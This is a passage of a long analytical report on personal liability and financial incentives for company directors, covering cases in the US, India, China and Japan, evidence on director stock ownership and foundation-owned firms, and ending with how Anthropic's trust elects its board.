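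The settlement was for $190 million, less than 3 per cent of the lower figure. The money comes from the directors' insurance, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*, although headlines reported that Zuckerberg and the directors had agreed to pay it. Because the suit was derivative, the money goes to Meta and not to the investors who sued, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). Meta also agreed to strengthen its privacy oversight and whistleblower protections. The court approved the terms in April 2026.

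Meta's directors included some of the richest people in the world, and the evidence was strong enough for a trial. But Meta was solvent and well insured, and the case ended as the reasoning of Black and colleagues predicts. The directors had to prepare to answer questions in public about what they had known, and the timing of the settlement suggests that they were willing to have the insurers pay a good deal to avoid doing so.

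### Legislatures restore the protection

The count by Black and colleagues ends in 2005. In the most conspicuous payment since then, Tesla's directors agreed in 2023 to return cash and stock options to settle a claim that they had overpaid themselves. As at Lone Star, the payment concerned the directors' own gains.

In a second article, on policy, Black and colleagues describe how American lawmakers have repeatedly acted to protect directors when personal liability became a real risk. After a court questioned in 1939 whether companies could indemnify directors, states passed laws allowing it. Delaware authorized exculpation in 1986, the year after *Van Gorkom*. In 1995 Congress made it harder to plead securities fraud and limited most defendants' liability to their own share of the blame.

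Changes to state law in 2025 gave directors more protection. Delaware narrowed the range of company records that shareholders may inspect before suing. Shareholders can generally still see minutes and papers prepared for the board, so a suit like the one against Blue Bell remains possible, but a suit that depends on private emails is harder to bring. Texas wrote the business judgment rule into statute and let public companies require a minimum shareholding from anyone who brings a derivative suit. Nevada already exempted directors from damages unless they had committed fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. Companies can move their legal home to another state, which gives each state a reason to protect directors.

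### Outside the United States

Outside directors in other countries are even less likely to pay. Black and colleagues examined Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and knew of only five cases since 1990 in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or a settlement themselves. Government agencies brought all five. Four were in Australia, where the head of the companies regulator had set out to bring high-profile cases. The fifth involved the directors of two Canadian banks that had failed in the 1980s.

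Private suits are rare in these countries because plaintiffs seldom profit from them. The loser generally pays part of the winner's legal costs, which discourages speculative claims and gives investors a reason to sue as few people as possible. Class actions were unavailable or uncertain in 2006. A shareholder who sues on the company's behalf bears the cost, but the company receives the money. Among the seven countries, only Japan gave lawyers much incentive to bring such suits. A regulator can bring a case that costs more than it recovers, which explains why the few payments resulted from cases brought by public officials.

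Outside directors risk paying legal costs as well as damages. Equitable Life, a British insurer that had nearly failed, sued its former board for $3 billion. The claim settled, but several non-executive directors still had to pay large legal bills. In response, Britain passed a law in 2004 letting companies cover directors' legal costs during a case.

### Whether directors should pay more often

Black and colleagues argue that near-zero liability for poor oversight is defensible, based on what would happen if careless directors regularly lost their savings. They think directors should pay for dishonesty, however.

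Directors with little stock gain almost nothing when a risky project succeeds. If they could lose everything when one failed, they would turn down ventures that were good for shareholders, or document each decision excessively to protect themselves. Wealthy people would be the most attractive targets for lawsuits and the first to refuse board seats, although they can most easily afford to resign on principle. Companies could raise directors' fees to attract them, but large fees would make directors less independent.

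Some critics reply that if even reckless directors almost never pay, the law encourages carelessness. The economist Achim Wambach raised a different objection. If a penalty works, nobody has to pay it, so the lack of payments might show that the law already deters directors well and that other incentives hardly matter. Black and colleagues reject this because whether directors pay depends so little on how badly they behaved. A director who was merely careless about a bond offering can lose a fortune if the company fails, while one who was far more negligent in other matters risks nothing. Directors can also protect themselves by spending more of the shareholders' money on insurance.

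If the law alone does not make directors careful, the case for leaving the law unchanged depends on reputation, professional norms and the unpleasantness of being sued. Black and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusion to countries where these pressures are strong. Almost all the evidence that directors lose board seats concerns failures that cost shareholders money, so the argument for low liability is weaker where the harm falls on the public.

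Black and colleagues also want to avoid caution by directors because it makes shareholders miss out on profitable risks. Shareholders can absorb the failure of one company by spreading their money over many, but people living beside a chemical plant can't spread their risk this way and would gain from some of that caution.

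## What happens when personal liability becomes a real threat?

Black and colleagues defend the American system of near-zero liability partly by predicting that sensible people would refuse board seats if they could easily lose their savings. This prediction is hard to test with American data because directors there have seldom faced a real threat of personal liability. India and China have both made that threat much more real since 2013, so they show whether it makes directors more careful or only leaves fewer people willing to serve.

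### India removes the protection

Until 2013, Indian company law held only an "officer in default" personally liable, meaning a managing director or someone else who ran the company from day to day. Independent directors were not liable, but many resigned for fear of liability after an accounting scandal at Satyam in 2009, and the government issued a circular to reassure them.

The Companies Act of 2013 reversed this position. An independent director became liable for wrongdoing committed with his knowledge and consent, or "where he had not acted diligently". The Act forbade companies to indemnify independent directors for corporate wrongdoing, and few Indian companies had directors' and officers' insurance. Directors in India therefore lacked most of the protections that American directors have. Courts have since frozen some directors' personal assets.

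Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen (2021), in *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?*, studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange from 2010 to 2016. They compared independent directors with inside directors, whose liability did not change when new liability rules took effect in April 2014. In the year before the rules took effect, 10.2 per cent of independent directors left their boards. The share rose to 13.9 per cent the next year, because more directors resigned before their terms ended, and fell to 8.6 per cent the year after. Turnover among inside directors stayed between 6.9 and 9.7 per cent throughout. The average board had 4.7 independent directors, so the increase comes to about one extra departure for every six companies.

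Turnover among independent directors had already been rising, from 6.1 per cent in 2010. New rules also arrived at about the same time as the liability, and several applied mainly to independent directors. Every board needed at least one woman, nobody could sit on more than seven boards, and independent directors could no longer receive stock options. A comparison with inside directors can't remove the effects of such rules, so Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen excluded the companies and directors that each rule affected, first separately and then all together. They still found higher turnover. Liability is the best explanation, although its exact share of the increase is uncertain.

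Departures rose most at companies where directors faced a higher risk of liability or received low pay. Directors were 3.7 percentage points more likely to leave after the reform if the company had a history of breaking listing rules, and 3.4 points more likely in industries known for corruption. They also left companies that were hard to oversee, such as those with many plants or large research budgets. Among the 200 largest companies, the only ones with data on pay, the increase came from those that paid directors little.

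Both careful and careless directors left. Directors with doctorates became 6.7 percentage points more likely to leave. Professors, and directors trained in accounting, finance or law, had been less likely than others to leave, but they became more likely to. Directors who had missed at least a quarter of the previous year's meetings became 5.8 percentage points more likely to leave. Many of those who resigned gave up every independent seat they held, and they were less likely than earlier leavers to take another the following year.

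There is some evidence that those who stayed worked harder. Independent directors had attended about 75 per cent of meetings on average, and attendance among those who stayed rose by about 3.5 percentage points from the two years before. However, the increase may also reflect a rise in meeting fees at the same time and the Act's instruction that directors try to attend every meeting.

The reform's effect on companies is less certain than its effect on director departures. Share prices fell by 0.59 per cent around the day the Act became law, but that date was the same for every company and the Act changed many other things. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen also added the share price change when a company announced an independent director's departure to the change when it announced the replacement. The total was 0.01 per cent before the reform and −1.15 per cent after it. The difference is only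 weakly significant, and part of it may reflect what investors infer about the company from a resignation. On paper, the new directors were as well qualified as earlier appointees.

### The Kangmei judgment

China raised its fines, and a judgment alarmed directors across the country. Kangmei Pharmaceutical, a large producer of Chinese medicine, overstated its cash by 88.6 billion yuan between 2016 and 2018. On 12 November 2021 a court in Guangzhou ordered the company to pay 55,326 investors 2.46 billion yuan, about $385 million.

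The court also held individuals liable for all or part of that sum. Mak and Loo (2021) report that three independent directors were liable for up to 10 per cent each, or about 246 million yuan, and two others for up to 5 per cent each, or about 123 million. Four of the five were university professors. The court found that they had failed in their duty of care, but not that they had joined in the fraud. Kangmei had paid them about 10,000 yuan a month, so even the smaller amount equalled about a thousand years of fees.

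It is unclear whether the five paid anything. They owed money only if the company and the main culprits left a shortfall, and in the same month a court approved a reorganization plan under which new investors put 6.5 billion yuan into Kangmei. Other directors reacted before anyone could know the outcome. Fortune's *A Chinese court fined five independent directors hundreds of millions of dollars* (2021) reported that independent directors of at least 20 listed companies had resigned within ten days. Chen, Zhang and Kroeger (2022), in *First Chinese special representative securities action spikes demand for D&O insurance*, count 27 companies within two weeks.

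The resignations affected fewer than 1 per cent of China's more than 4,500 listed companies. Most of these directors cited personal reasons, and Mak and Loo think it is unclear how many left because of the judgment. But Liao (2021) wrote in *Outside Directors of Chinese Firms Are Getting Hard to Find* that companies were finding it increasingly difficult to replace those who left, because the risks outweighed the pay.

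Fines had already risen under a new Securities Law, in force from March 2020, which raised the maximum for an individual director from 300,000 to 5 million yuan. Beneish, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exodus*, argue that when the penalty is 17 times larger, the highest risk of punishment at which a seat is still worth having is 17 times smaller. Chen and colleagues put an independent director's average pay at about 84,000 yuan a year. If a director weighed only the fee against the maximum fine, the seat was worth keeping as long as the yearly chance of that fine was no more than 28 per cent under the old law, or 1.7 per cent under the new one.

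Beneish and colleagues found that resignations increased after the law, particularly at companies that paid directors little or were more likely to misreport their accounts. Directors who resigned had often voted against management first, mainly because they couldn't tell whether the accounts were reliable. Yang's later results in *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* suggest that their replacements were less able monitors, which would have weakened oversight at the companies that most needed it.

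Kangmei's chairman, not its independent directors, planned the fraud, and he went to prison for 12 years. *Corporate Scandals and Law Reforms in China* (2026) argues that the Chinese market still lacks the means to deter fraud by controlling shareholders. Heavier liability for independent directors puts pressure on people who have less information than those shareholders and little power over them.

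### Thirteen trillion yen

The sums in the Kangmei case were far beyond what a professor could pay, but they were small compared with an award in Japan. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three reactors melted down. Shareholders sued former executives of its owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), on the company's behalf. In 2022 a court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen ($97 billion) for failing to prepare for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022).

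The case centred on a 2002 government assessment of earthquake risk. According to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025), the assessment pointed to a possible tsunami of up to 15.6 metres, and the one that struck was about 15 metres high. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have prevented the disaster by taking such estimates seriously, for example by putting an emergency power source on higher ground. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the executives replied that the risk was unpredictable and the studies were not credible.

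On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court accepted the executives' argument and cancelled the award. It held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami, and that the experts' long-term predictions were not "pressing data" that called for immediate action, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. In March the Supreme Court had acquitted two of the executives of manslaughter, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, and had closed the case against the former chairman because he had died.

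The High Court's test matters for any rare disaster because the warnings beforehand are usually long-term estimates that experts dispute. A court that requires pressing evidence will therefore seldom find anyone liable. The opposite rule would also be impractical, since directors would have to act on every alarming study. Because the two courts reached opposite conclusions about the same assessment, an executive reading it before the disaster could not have known what the law required.

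The four were inside directors, as Hamabe notes in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. An outside director usually knows less about a company's plants than its executives do. If the executives could not foresee the tsunami, a court would be even less likely to find that an outside director should have foreseen it.

### Why a larger award adds nothing

Even if the award had survived, a far smaller one would have deterred the executives almost as much. Economists call people judgment-proof when they cannot pay the damages they owe. The part of an award that exceeds their wealth costs them nothing, so it gives them no extra reason to be careful.

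Suppose that each TEPCO executive owned 500 million yen, about $3.6 million, and that pressing the company to protect the plant would have lowered his chance of having to pay damages by 1 percentage point. The table shows how much that effort would have been worth to him for awards of different sizes.

| Damages he owes | What he loses | Value to him of a 1-point lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million yen | 100 million yen | 1 million yen |
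| 500 million yen | 500 million yen | 5 million yen |
| 50 billion yen | 500 million yen | 5 million yen |
| 3.33 trillion yen (a quarter of the award) | 500 million yen | 5 million yen |

If arguing for the work would have cost the executive in the example 10 million yen in lost bonuses and goodwill, he would have kept quiet in every case. If he had been able to pay his full quarter of the damages, the same effort would have been worth 33 billion yen to him. Because he could not, he had no more reason to prevent a disaster that ruins a region than one that does 500 million yen of damage.

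Once an award exceeds a director's wealth, only a greater chance of having to pay it can strengthen the incentive. Legal uncertainty and delay reduce that chance. In the TEPCO case, 20 years passed between the assessment and the award, and three more before the High Court cancelled it. People may fear ruin more than this implies, since losing everything is more than twice as bad as losing half. A director's wealth does not limit a prison sentence, but the Supreme Court's acquittals show how hard it is to convict anyone for failing to act on a disputed forecast.

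### Fines that directors can pay

Chinese regulators have changed directors' behaviour with much smaller penalties. *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2021), the working paper behind their later article on penalized colleagues, reports an average fine of about $24,000 per individual, roughly two years' pay for an independent directorship in 2019. Regulators also banned 357 people from the securities market, 113 of them for life. Penalized independent directors later held fewer independent directorships and earned less from each.

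After a colleague was penalized, directors became about twice as likely to vote against management. Ding and colleagues compared these directors with others in the same year who had no link to anyone penalized, so a general tightening of enforcement cannot explain the difference. The reaction was stronger at the kinds of company that regulators penalized more often, such as small and unprofitable ones. The true effect may be larger, because a penalty probably also alarms directors with no link to the person penalized.

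Dissent was still very rare. Independent directors opposed management or abstained in 0.12 per cent of votes, so doubling the rate brings it to about one vote in 400.

### When it pays to leave

Directors facing more liability can carry on as before, work harder or leave. Working harder takes time and removes only part of the risk. If they leave, they lose their fee and are no longer at risk from future decisions, although they can still be liable for past ones.

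A hypothetical example shows when each choice makes sense. A director earns 84,000 yuan a year, the average fee in China, and careful oversight would take time worth 30,000 yuan. The expected yearly loss from liability is the chance of being held liable that year multiplied by what the director would lose.

| Share of the risk that careful work removes | Stays, with no extra care | Stays and works carefully | Leaves |
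|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | Expected loss below 84,000 yuan | Never | Above 84,000 yuan |
| Half | Below 60,000 yuan | 60,000 to 108,000 yuan | Above 108,000 yuan |
| Nine-tenths | Below about 33,000 yuan | About 33,000 to 540,000 yuan | Above 540,000 yuan |

If careful work removes only a third of the risk, no level of liability makes this director careful. As the threat grows, the director stays complacent until it is large enough to prompt resignation. In general, liability can make a director careful only if the cost of care is less than the fee multiplied by the share of the risk that care removes. Here, a third of the 84,000 yuan fee is 28,000 yuan, less than the 30,000 that care costs.

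The Indian and Chinese evidence fits this rule. Directors left companies that paid little and companies that were hard to oversee, where care takes more effort and achieves less. Jiang and colleagues found that voting against a proposal lowers a Chinese director's chance of a penalty. Because voting takes much less time than investigating a company's accounts, that lower risk can be enough to motivate a director to do it.

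American companies have sometimes responded to legal risk by improving their boards. *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) reports that after *Investors Bancorp*, a Delaware court ruling on directors' pay, companies incorporated there added independent members with more qualifications or larger networks to the committees that set pay. Companies may have wanted experts to keep them out of court, or people without expertise may have refused to serve. Expertise probably removes much of the risk in decisions about pay, which are few and easy to document. By contrast, *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* (Masulis, Shen and Zou, 2020) found that companies recruited better independent directors after a ruling made class actions harder to bring.

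The example leaves out prestige and contacts, which would keep some directors on a board longer. It also gives all directors the same amount to lose, but those with savings and a professional reputation lose more from a judgment than those with neither, so they leave at a lower level of risk. Judgment-proof directors are the most willing to stay, and liability affects them least. A director without stock has only the fee and the prestige of the seat to weigh against the risk, while one with a large holding may stay to protect that investment.

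### What insurance takes away

When directors fear personal liability, companies usually respond by insuring them. Only about 15 per cent of Chinese listed companies had directors' and officers' insurance before the recent surge in demand. Chen and colleagues report that more than 50 companies asked one insurer, Ping An, about buying it in the week after the Kangmei judgment. Yang found that three times as many companies bought the insurance after the new Securities Law, even though it had become much more expensive.

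Insurance reduces directors' expected loss, which makes them more willing to stay but also less careful. The director in the middle row of the table would work carefully if the expected loss were 80,000 yuan. A policy that covers three-quarters of any loss reduces this to 20,000, so the director no longer thinks of leaving but also has no reason to do the extra work. An insurer could restore some of the incentive by charging more for careless directors, but the company pays the premium, so a director who doesn't read the board papers would not pay the increase.

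Insurance can't remove every penalty. Chen and colleagues note that policies traditionally exclude regulators' fines, which makes fines a more dependable threat than damages. Indian policies also typically exclude fraud and criminal and regulatory penalties. But governments have also reduced directors' liability. Yang reports that two years after China's new law, further regulation exempted independent directors from penalties in various circumstances. According to Glass Lewis' *China's Independent Director System Faces Reforms* (2023), rules that took effect in September 2023 aimed to match these directors' responsibilities better to their rights. American legislatures had done the same after *Van Gorkom*, reducing directors' exposure to liability.

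Insurance can also be a sign that a company is risky for its directors. Beneish and colleagues found that Chinese independent directors at insured companies were less likely to resign than those at uninsured companies before the new law, but more likely to resign after it. They conclude that the companies most likely to misreport had been the most eager to buy insurance.

Even insured directors appear to respond somewhat to the law. *Director Liability Protection, Earnings Management, and Audit Pricing* (2015) cites a survey in which every American company had liability insurance for its directors, yet finds that liability laws still matter, perhaps because directors want to avoid the time and expense of a lawsuit. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen describe a study by Donelson and Yust (2014) of a 2001 Nevada law that reduced the liability of both directors and officers. Companies there lost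 value afterwards and restated their accounts more often. The study cannot separate the two groups, so the additional restatements may be due to executives, who prepare the accounts, rather than the outside directors who review them.

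## Do directors who own stock guard better against large risks?

Stock is the usual way to give directors something to lose. Yermack estimated that it supplied about half of the median director's financial incentive. How much a company gives up by not granting stock depends on what directors who own stock do differently and which losses they bear through their shares.

### Stock, profits and failing chief executives

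Directors of American companies were once often large shareholders. Bhagat and Tookes (2011), in *Voluntary and mandatory skin in the game*, describe how professional managers came to dominate large companies and filled the boards with associates who owned little or no stock. If paying directors in stock restores an owner's motive to monitor management, companies whose directors own more stock should earn more, and their boards should dismiss failing chief executives sooner, which limits the damage.

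Bhagat, Carey and Elson (1999), in *Director ownership, corporate performance, and management turnover*, studied both performance and turnover using American data for 1992 to 1996. Jagannathan (1996), in *Internal Control Mechanisms and Forced CEO Turnover*, found that poorly performing chief executives lost their jobs sooner where the other directors owned more stock. Bhagat and Tookes cite a 2008 study by Bhagat and Bolton with the same result.

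Bhagat and Bolton (2019) provide the largest body of evidence on profits in *Corporate governance and firm performance*, using nearly 15,000 yearly observations of S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2016. They ranked companies by the dollar value of the median director's stock, because that director could hold the swing vote. The average would have been misleading, since one large owner often pushes it above $30 million. They then compared each company's operating income over the next two years, as a percentage of assets, with the industry norm.

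| Companies ranked by directors' stock | Stock of the median director | Later return on assets, relative to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | $219,000 | −0.87 points |
| Second quarter | $813,000 | −0.35 points |
| Third quarter | $2.03 million | +0.41 points |
| Highest quarter | $5.35 million | +0.86 points |

The gap between the highest and lowest quarters is 1.73 percentage points, or $173 million a year for a company with $10 billion of assets. The relationship held after Bhagat and Bolton controlled for company size, debt, industry and research spending, and it was strongest during the financial crisis.

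It is much less clear that the stock caused the profits. A director's holding is worth more when the share price has risen, and companies that have done well often go on doing well, so some link would appear even if directors did nothing to improve profits. Directors may also hold on to stock because they expect good results. Bhagat and Bolton tested this second explanation by keeping only the cases in which the chief executive had not traded the company's shares for two years, reasoning that insiders who expect unusual results trade on them. The link remained in those cases. They also tried to isolate the effect of stock by predicting each board's holdings from the proportion of its members who were chief executives elsewhere. That method works only if such directors affect profits in no other way, which is hard to believe given their experience running companies.

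Bhagat and Bolton found no link between directors' stock and later share returns. They explain that investors would already have paid more for a well-governed company. This is reasonable, but there would also be no link if the stock had no effect.

Bhagat and Tookes studied the rules on directors' stock ownership at S&P 500 companies in 2003 and 2005. The proportion of companies with a binding rule rose from 35 to 62 per cent between those years. In 2005 the average requirement was about four times the yearly cash retainer, but the median holding was around 25 times the retainer. The next year's profits were related to the stock that directors held by choice but not to the stock that companies required.

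Bhagat and Tookes conclude that companies set the required amounts at about the right level and that voluntary holdings motivate directors. A simpler explanation is that directors choose to hold stock in companies they think will prosper. Chief Executive's *Better Boards*, an article for practitioners, recommends that directors buy shares with their own money, partly because directors of the most successful companies in its study already had large stakes before any grant programme. Those directors could equally have bought shares because they expected their companies to do well. If so, requiring directors to own stock would not reproduce the pattern seen with voluntary holdings.

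Bhagat and Tookes also found that companies paying directors a larger cash retainer had higher profits the following year, independently of stock. This may be because prosperous companies pay more, but the finding does not support critics' fear that fixed fees make directors idle.

### Options and the accounts

Options give directors a stronger incentive than shares do. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so it pays nothing if the market price ends below that price and gains dollar for dollar above it. Suppose an audit committee member holds options on 10,000 shares at $50 and the shares trade at $55. The auditor finds that the company has slightly overstated its profits. If the company corrects the error, it will miss analysts' published forecast and the shares will fall to $49. The correction would cost the member $50,000, while letting the error stand would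 cost nothing unless somebody found it before the member could sell. Directors respond to meeting fees of $1,000, so a sum fifty times larger could plausibly affect their judgement.

Archambeault, DeZoort and Hermanson (2008), in *Audit Committee Incentive Compensation and Accounting Restatements*, compared 153 companies that had restated their accounts with 153 similar companies that had not. As they predicted, short-term option grants to audit committee members were associated with more restatements. They also predicted that long-term incentive pay would make restatements less likely, but the results contradicted this, which weakens the common advice to fix the problem by making directors wait longer for their money.

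Keune and Johnstone (2015), in *Audit Committee Incentives and the Resolution of Detected Misstatements*, studied errors that had already been found, which managers can sometimes leave uncorrected. When audit committees held more long-term options, managers were more likely to be allowed to leave errors that inflated profits, if the company had narrowly missed, met or narrowly beaten its analysts' forecast. A small correction would matter most to the share price in those cases. They controlled for the chief executive's own options and for features of the committee and the auditor, so the pattern is not merely a side effect of managers also being paid in options.

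One experiment suggests the opposite. According to Accounting Today's *Audit Committee Comp Influences Auditor Support*, Jim Bierstaker and his colleagues gave 56 audit committee members a written case about an accounting dispute between managers and the auditor. Some read that the company paid them entirely in cash, and others that 80 per cent of their pay was in options, either short-term or long-term. Those with long-term options were more likely to side with the auditor. Because the researchers decided which pay each person read about, the result can't come from cautious people choosing cautious companies. But nobody stood to lose real money, and there were only about 19 people per group.

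The evidence from actual companies deserves more weight than the experiment, which used a written case and left out the temptation in question. None of this evidence concerns ordinary shares, whose holders lose when the price falls as well as gain when it rises. For the narrow job of checking accounts, though, a committee member with no options has one fewer reason to let an error pass.

### Where the shareholder's loss stops

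Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only the value of their shares. Creditors, neighbours and customers bear whatever harm the company cannot pay for. This matters little if the company's worst mistake would cost less than the company is worth, but a great deal if it would cost far more.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is considering a gamble that has a 99 per cent chance of earning it $10 billion and a 1 per cent chance of destroying it and doing $5 trillion of harm to other people.

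| | Chance | Shareholders | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gamble succeeds | 99% | +$10 billion | 0 |
| The gamble fails | 1% | −$100 billion | −$5 trillion |
| Expected value | | +$8.9 billion | −$50 billion |

Shareholders should want the company to go ahead, since they gain $8.9 billion on average. Counting everyone's gains and losses, the gamble loses $41.1 billion on average. Shareholders come out ahead on average as long as the chance of failure is below about 9 per cent, but for everyone together the gamble is worth taking only if that chance is below about 0.2 per cent, or one in 511.

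Holding the company liable for the harm would not close this gap. The failure would already have destroyed the $100 billion from which the company would have paid, so the company, like the TEPCO executives, could not pay. A penalty would affect the shareholders' calculations only if it came before the disaster.

Some shareholders would nevertheless lose more than the value of their shares in this company, because they own shares in many others. If other companies in their portfolios bore more than about 18 per cent of the $5 trillion, the gamble would cost these investors more than it earned them. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a case in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the plaintiff argued that directors owe their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, and so should run a company in the way that is best for the whole economy. The court dismissed the suit. Its opinion quotes two scholars,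 Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who think lawyers hardly discuss the focus of directors' duties on a single company because it is so fundamental. The value of a director's own stock likewise depends on that one company.

There is some evidence that directors who own stock are more careful about risk. Bhagat and Bolton studied the 100 largest American financial institutions around 2008 and found that those whose directors owned more stock were less risky, both before and during the crisis. A director with much of his wealth in one bank's stock has more reason to fear its collapse than a diversified investor does. But the stock gives him no further reason to care how much damage the collapse does elsewhere.

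Stock also rewards risk when its owner can sell before the loss arrives. Bhagat and Bolton illustrate this with a project that works like the roll of a die. Each year, five of the six outcomes bring in $500 million, while the sixth brings a loss that grows by about $500 million a year. The average result is a gain of $333 million in the first year and zero in the fifth. By the eighth, if the loss is still growing, the average is a loss of $250 million. Senior executives know that the loss grows but investors don't, so they value the project highly when the company announces it. Anyone who knows the truth and can sell in the first few years can profit from a project that is bad for the company. A rule that directors must keep their stock until long after they leave the board would remove this incentive, but they could still lose no more than the value of the stock.

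### Companies that trustees control

Many companies in northern Europe are controlled by an industrial foundation, a nonprofit body that owns one or more businesses and has no owners of its own. Its trustees usually choose their own successors and have no claim on the profits. Bosch, the German engineering company, has such an owner, as do Novo Nordisk and Maersk in Denmark. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in Denmark, about 400 of which own economically important companies. Like the trustees at Anthropic, these trustees oversee a company without owning stock in it, but in their case the foundation owns the shares.

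Economic theory gives several reasons to expect such companies to do badly. Lecture slides from the Center for Corporate Governance in Copenhagen list the lack of a personal profit motive, poor spreading of risk, protection from takeovers, goals other than profit, and the danger that managers will control the trustees.

Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, used the accounts of the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than the others. The slides summarise later work by Thomsen and others, which found that taxes and monopoly did not explain the good performance, that German foundation-owned companies also did well, and that risk-adjusted share returns were no different. Foundation-owned companies also take less risk and grow more slowly than listed companies owned by investors.

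*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to show that foundations rarely sell, and that their companies borrow less, replace managers less often and survive longer. The lower turnover is hard to interpret alongside the American studies, in which directors with stock were quicker to dismiss a failing chief executive. Trustees without stock may be slow to act, or they may be patient with managers who deserve it. Since profits did not suffer, any slowness cannot have cost much on average.

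*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2013) compares 113 foundation-owned companies using a combined measure called managerial distance. The measure roughly captures how far a company's structure lets trustees judge it from outside, with the information an owner would have and the decisions an owner would make. At one extreme, trustees might also manage the company, and so have to judge their own work. At the other, they might meet separately, read the results and decide whether the company's directors should stay. Hansmann and Thomsen call trustees in this second position "virtual owners". Companies with more managerial distance performed better, and the link was robust.

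This result suggests that structure can replace some of the effect of owning stock, though it concerns only profit. The distance that helps trustees recognize a poor return might also help them recognize a danger, but Hansmann and Thomsen did not test that. An arrangement that makes trustees think like profit-seeking owners could lead them to accept the gamble in the example.

Selection could explain part of the good record of foundation-owned companies, because a company must be healthy before it can support a foundation. Suppose that half of all companies are strong, with a 90 per cent chance of lasting twenty years, and half are weak, with a 50 per cent chance. The average is 70 per cent. If founders give only strong companies to foundations, 90 per cent of foundation-owned companies would last, even if the trustees contribute nothing. Selection explains less of the result on managerial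 distance, because a foundation owned every company in that comparison. But a successful company may find it easier to recruit independent trustees, so success could cause distance as well as result from it.

Thomsen and colleagues point out that the foundations' charters also oblige the trustees to keep the company for the long run and help it survive. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (Thomsen, 2018) describes the foundation law and government supervision they work under. Long survival and low debt may therefore show that people without a profit motive can carry out a clear written purpose when someone checks on them. That is encouraging, but the purpose is to preserve the company. Trustees who took it seriously would refuse the gamble in the example because it has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the company. The same instruction would give them no reason to refuse if the company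 could survive the disaster while outsiders bore the harm.

Some foundation-owned companies seem to treat outsiders better. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of 28 countries in which such companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than others on environmental, social and governance measures while remaining financially competitive. But founders who care about these issues may be more likely to set up a foundation, so the ownership itself may not explain the difference. The scores also mostly reflect everyday conduct, and a company can score well while running a small risk of something terrible.

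### The gamble without stock

In the example, one director of the $100 billion company owns $1.7 million of its stock, about the average for the median director in Bhagat and Bolton's data, and another owns none. Both would lose their seats if the company collapsed, and each seat is worth $1 million by Yermack's estimate. The table shows what approving the gamble would be worth on average to each director at different chances of disaster.

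| Chance of disaster | Everyone together | $1.7 million of stock | The seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +$4.9 billion | +$168,000 | −$1,000 |
| 1% | −$41.1 billion | +$151,000 | −$10,000 |
| 15% | −$757 billion | −$111,000 | −$150,000 |

Without stock, a director loses the $151,000 incentive to approve the gamble at a 1 per cent risk. This is the best argument for not giving directors stock, but it applies only where a company can do far more harm than it can pay for. The director also loses any reward for approving the gamble at a 0.1 per cent risk, when it is good for everyone. A director who cared only about keeping the board seat would reject the gamble at either level of risk.

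Even the small incentive for caution can be outweighed. If voting against a gamble with a 1 per cent risk raised a director's chance of not being re-elected by more than 1 percentage point, a director without stock would do better to approve it. Managers or shareholders who want the gamble could easily reduce the director's chance of re-election by that much.

Neither director has much reason to find out how large the risk is. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent rather than 0.1 per cent, the expected loss to everyone together is about $46 billion higher. The expected loss to the director with stock is higher by only about $17,000 on the shares and $9,000 on the board seat, and the director without stock faces only the $9,000.

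## What do trustees and directors of AI developers stand to gain or lose?

Anthropic bars its trustees, who elect a majority of the board, from owning its stock, but it pays the directors they elect partly in stock. The trustees therefore gain nothing when the company's value rises, while those directors gain a little. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the directors and also owns about a quarter of the company.

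Much of what outsiders know about Anthropic's arrangements comes from its first public sale of shares. On 26 October 2026 it filed a registration statement, the document in which a company must describe itself to investors before such a sale. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), buyers in the sale paid $83 a share, which valued the company at about $1.1 trillion on the shares then outstanding. Trading began on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November.

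### Who chooses Anthropic's directors

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and the purpose written into its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. When Anthropic announced the trust, it explained that this legal form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to the public or give them a reason to serve it. It presented the trust as a way to supply both the accountability and the incentive.

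The trust owns one share of Class T stock, which carries no claim on profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holder of this class elects and removes a majority of the authorized directors, currently four of seven. Those four can outvote the rest of the board on most matters, including who is chief executive. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. An Anthropic spokesperson said the same in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* in December 2023, when the trust elected only one of five directors.

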